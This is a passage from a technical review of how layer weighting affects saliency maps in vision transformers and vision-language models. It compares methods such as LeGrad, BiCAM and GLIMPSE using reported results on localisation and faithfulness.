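The layers also don't have equal influence. Bousselham and colleagues averaged the gradients inside the object's outline on PASCAL VOC photographs and found that late layers usually contributed most. Three ViT-L/14 models with the same architecture and training objective had different profiles:

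- *Laion400M*: the last layer was strongest, but the middle layers were also fairly active.
- *OpenAI*: the last layer was strongest.
- *MetaCLIP*: the second-to-last layer was strongest.

The class "person" depended more on middle layers in all the models, perhaps because people are common in the training data and the models recognise them early. These differences are a problem for any fixed set of depth weights. The profiles don't show how large the imbalance is, though, because the study rescaled each one to a 0–1 range.

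The effect of including more layers in the saliency map depended on the model and the test. When Bousselham and colleagues removed the least relevant regions first, ViT-B/16 did best with few layers, while the larger ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 improved with more. When they tested how well the maps located objects named in a prompt, all three models improved with more layers until the gains levelled off. They suggest that larger models gather information into the class token over more layers.

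A separate test compared using intermediate class scores with using only the last layer's features. When the least relevant regions were removed first, intermediate scores raised the result from 49.3 to 54.5 on ViT-L/14 and from 59.6 to 61.7 on ViT-H/14. This supports using information from several layers, but it gives little evidence about the best weights because all the layers in the average had the same coefficient.

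The same averaging barely helped Grad-CAM. On ViT-B/16, it raised the location score from 8.7 to 9.5, while LeGrad scored 48.4. Bousselham and colleagues attribute this to differences in the range of activations between layers. Normalising each Grad-CAM map before averaging would test this explanation, but they don't report trying it. Grad-CAM's averaged gradients could also be the cause, as they were in the early layers of convolutional networks.

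### BiCAM adds only the late layers

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, present BiCAM, which leaves out the first third of the layers and adds the rest with equal weights. For each patch, the method multiplies together the class token's attention to the patch, the information the token receives from the patch and the gradient of the class score. It keeps negative scores, so the map also shows evidence against the class.

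A plain sum makes more sense for BiCAM's maps than for maps of the residual stream, because each map describes what one attention step adds to the class token, not the running total up to that point. Some double counting remains, because the gradient at an early layer includes that layer's effect through later ones. BiCAM also softens the attention proportions, so the scores aren't exact contributions.

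Su and Luo tested different numbers of layers on a 12-layer ViT-B/16 with PASCAL VOC images. They measured faithfulness as the area under the accuracy curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first.

| Layers in the sum | Overlap with the object (IoU) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 0.149 | 0.350 |
| Last 4 | 0.209 | 0.457 |
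| Last 8 | 0.370 | 0.463 |
| All 12 | 0.284 | 0.475 |

The paper uses the last eight layers and attributes the lower overlap between the map and the object when all 12 are combined to noise from the early layers. But combining all 12 gave the highest faithfulness, so the first four layers may have added information about what the model used while making the map fit the object less well.

The overlap score is also sensitive to the spread of values in each map, because Su and Luo scale each map to run from 0 to 1 and keep everything above 0.5. Softening the attention slightly more lowered the overlap from 0.370 to 0.206 but raised faithfulness from 0.463 to 0.490. The overlap result is therefore a weak reason to discard the early layers.

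Other methods also choose which layers to include. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, blame the weakness of some transformer explanations on "improper aggregation of information across layers" and propose skipping the first layers. *FocusViT* (2026) selects layers adaptively. Skipping a layer gives it a weight of 0, so these methods don't count every layer equally, even when they weight the remaining layers equally.

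### Which layers locate the evidence in vision-language models

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether attention in six of these models marks the part of the image that contains the answer. They used four sets of questions that mostly require reading text in images, such as receipts and documents.

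The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a patch containing evidence scores higher than one without it, so chance is 50%. The selected layers are the 10% of layers that performed best on 100 labelled examples.

| Model and number of layers | All layers | Early half | Late half | Selected layers | Range of selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, 32 | 75.9 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 83.6 | 14–19 |
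| LLaVA 13B, 40 | 76.3 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 84.4 | 13–16 |
| Qwen 7B, 28 | 68.5 | 59.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 18–24 |
| Qwen 32B, 64 | 57.0 | 51.3 | 67.6 | 79.1 | 49–56 |
| Gemma 4B, 34 | 59.5 | 56.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 | 17–23 |
| Gemma 27B, 62 | 61.8 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 81.2 | 35–58 |

In every model, the late half of the layers did better than all the layers together, and the early half did worst. Averaging all the layers equally was therefore a poor way to locate the evidence. But the very last layers were rarely the best. The selected layers in LLaVA 13B are all in the first half of the network, and those in Qwen 32B are about four fifths of the way through.

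The gains in the column for selected layers come partly from a second step, which replaces isolated bright patches with the average of their neighbours. Liu and colleagues measured how much each step helped when the maps were used to highlight evidence in the picture before the model answered. The share of exactly correct answers was 73.4% with the full method, 71.0% without layer selection and 70.9% without replacing isolated patches, so the two steps helped about equally.

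*Chain-of-Thought Compression Should Not Be Blind* (2026) also found intermediate layers most useful. It used attention to the picture to decide which parts of a model's written reasoning to keep. Accuracy was 48.2% with intermediate layers and 46.8% with the final ones, while shallow layers did worst. This evidence is indirect because the attention scores were used to select words rather than to mark regions of a picture.

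A saliency map can also locate the evidence without explaining the model's answer. Liu and colleagues found that deep layers often attended to the right region even when the model answered incorrectly, so a map of that attention would not explain the mistake.

### GLIMPSE weights layers by gradient and depth

Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, uses much more unequal weights. The method explains whole written answers by making a map for each generated word and then combining them. Within a layer, it multiplies attention by its positive gradient, combines the heads and rescales each row to sum to 1. This removes the layer's original scale. A depth weight αₗ then sets its strength:

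αₗ = gₗsₗ / Σₖ gₖsₖ, with sₗ proportional to exp(0.2 · l)

Here gₗ is the size of the layer's attention gradient, and sₗ is a *depth prior*, which favours later layers in advance. If Eₗ is the rescaled map of layer l, the method starts with R = I and updates it at each layer:

R ← R + (I + αₗEₗ)R

The update looks like rollout, but the result is close to a weighted sum. Each step multiplies R by 2I + αₗEₗ. Apart from a common factor, the product over all the layers is

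I + ½ · Σₗ αₗEₗ + terms that multiply several layers

Since the weights add up to 1, the sum in the middle totals 0.5 for each token. All the terms that multiply several layers add up to at most 0.15. At least 77% of the relevance a word receives from other tokens therefore comes from a plain weighted sum, so the depth weights matter a great deal.

Shen tested the weights on Qwen2.5-VL 32B, which has 64 layers, by comparing the maps with places that people had marked as relevant. Each map was scored by standardising it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaging it over the 5% of positions that people considered most important. A random map would score about 0.

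| Version | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Full method, rate 0.2 | 1.014 |
| Depth prior only | 0.918 |
| Gradient size only | −0.210 |
| Rate 0.5 | 0.911 |
| Rate 1.0 | 0.883 |
| Last 38 layers | 1.011 |
| Last 20 layers | 0.984 |

Removing the depth prior made the maps worse than random. But this doesn't test equal weights, because each layer's weight still depends on the size of its gradients. In pre-norm models, gradients tend to be larger in early layers, so removing the prior may have given those layers most of the weight. An older method that Shen calls TMME, which accumulates gradient-weighted attention without a depth prior, scored almost the same, at −0.205. Restricting TMME to the last 12 layers raised its score to 0.591.

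With a rate of 0.2, the prior halves about every 3.5 layers going back from the output. Before the gradients are included, the last layer has 18% of the total weight, the last 20 layers have 98% and the first 26 have only 0.05%. This explains why using only the last 38 layers, about 60% of the network, made almost no difference. The gradients of the first 26 layers would have to be about 200 times as large as those of the rest for these layers to have a tenth of the total weight.

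Shen argues that the weighting preserves useful information from early layers and that a strong gradient can override the prior. But in a network this deep, a layer halfway through would need a gradient about 600 times as large as the last layer's to get the same weight. In practice, the method resembles BiCAM's choice to leave out early layers, but with a gradual cutoff.

The prior also seems to help within the last 20 layers. Without it, the score for those layers fell from 0.984 to 0.670 according to the results table, but to 0.490 according to the text. The drop is large either way, but its size is uncertain.

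All these comparisons measure agreement with people. Shen also tested faithfulness by deleting and restoring patches. GLIMPSE did better than the other saliency methods, and the human maps did better than GLIMPSE, so agreement with people may be a reasonable guide to faithfulness on this dataset. But Shen doesn't report how the depth weights affect the faithfulness results.

### The missing comparison

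No published experiment seems to compare raw maps, equalised maps and learned depth weights on the same transformer with the same saliency method. Shen's closest example of equal weighting is a baseline that averages ordinary attention over all 64 layers. It scored 0.485, well above the −0.210 for GLIMPSE without its prior, but the two use different maps as well as different weights.

Setting every depth weight in GLIMPSE to 1/64 would test equal weighting, because the rows of its layer maps already sum to 1 and each layer would then contribute the same total. The corresponding test for LeGrad would rescale each layer map before averaging. A full comparison would also include weights fitted on one set of pictures and tested on another. It would measure both faithfulness and location, because BiCAM's results show that the two can favour different numbers of layers.
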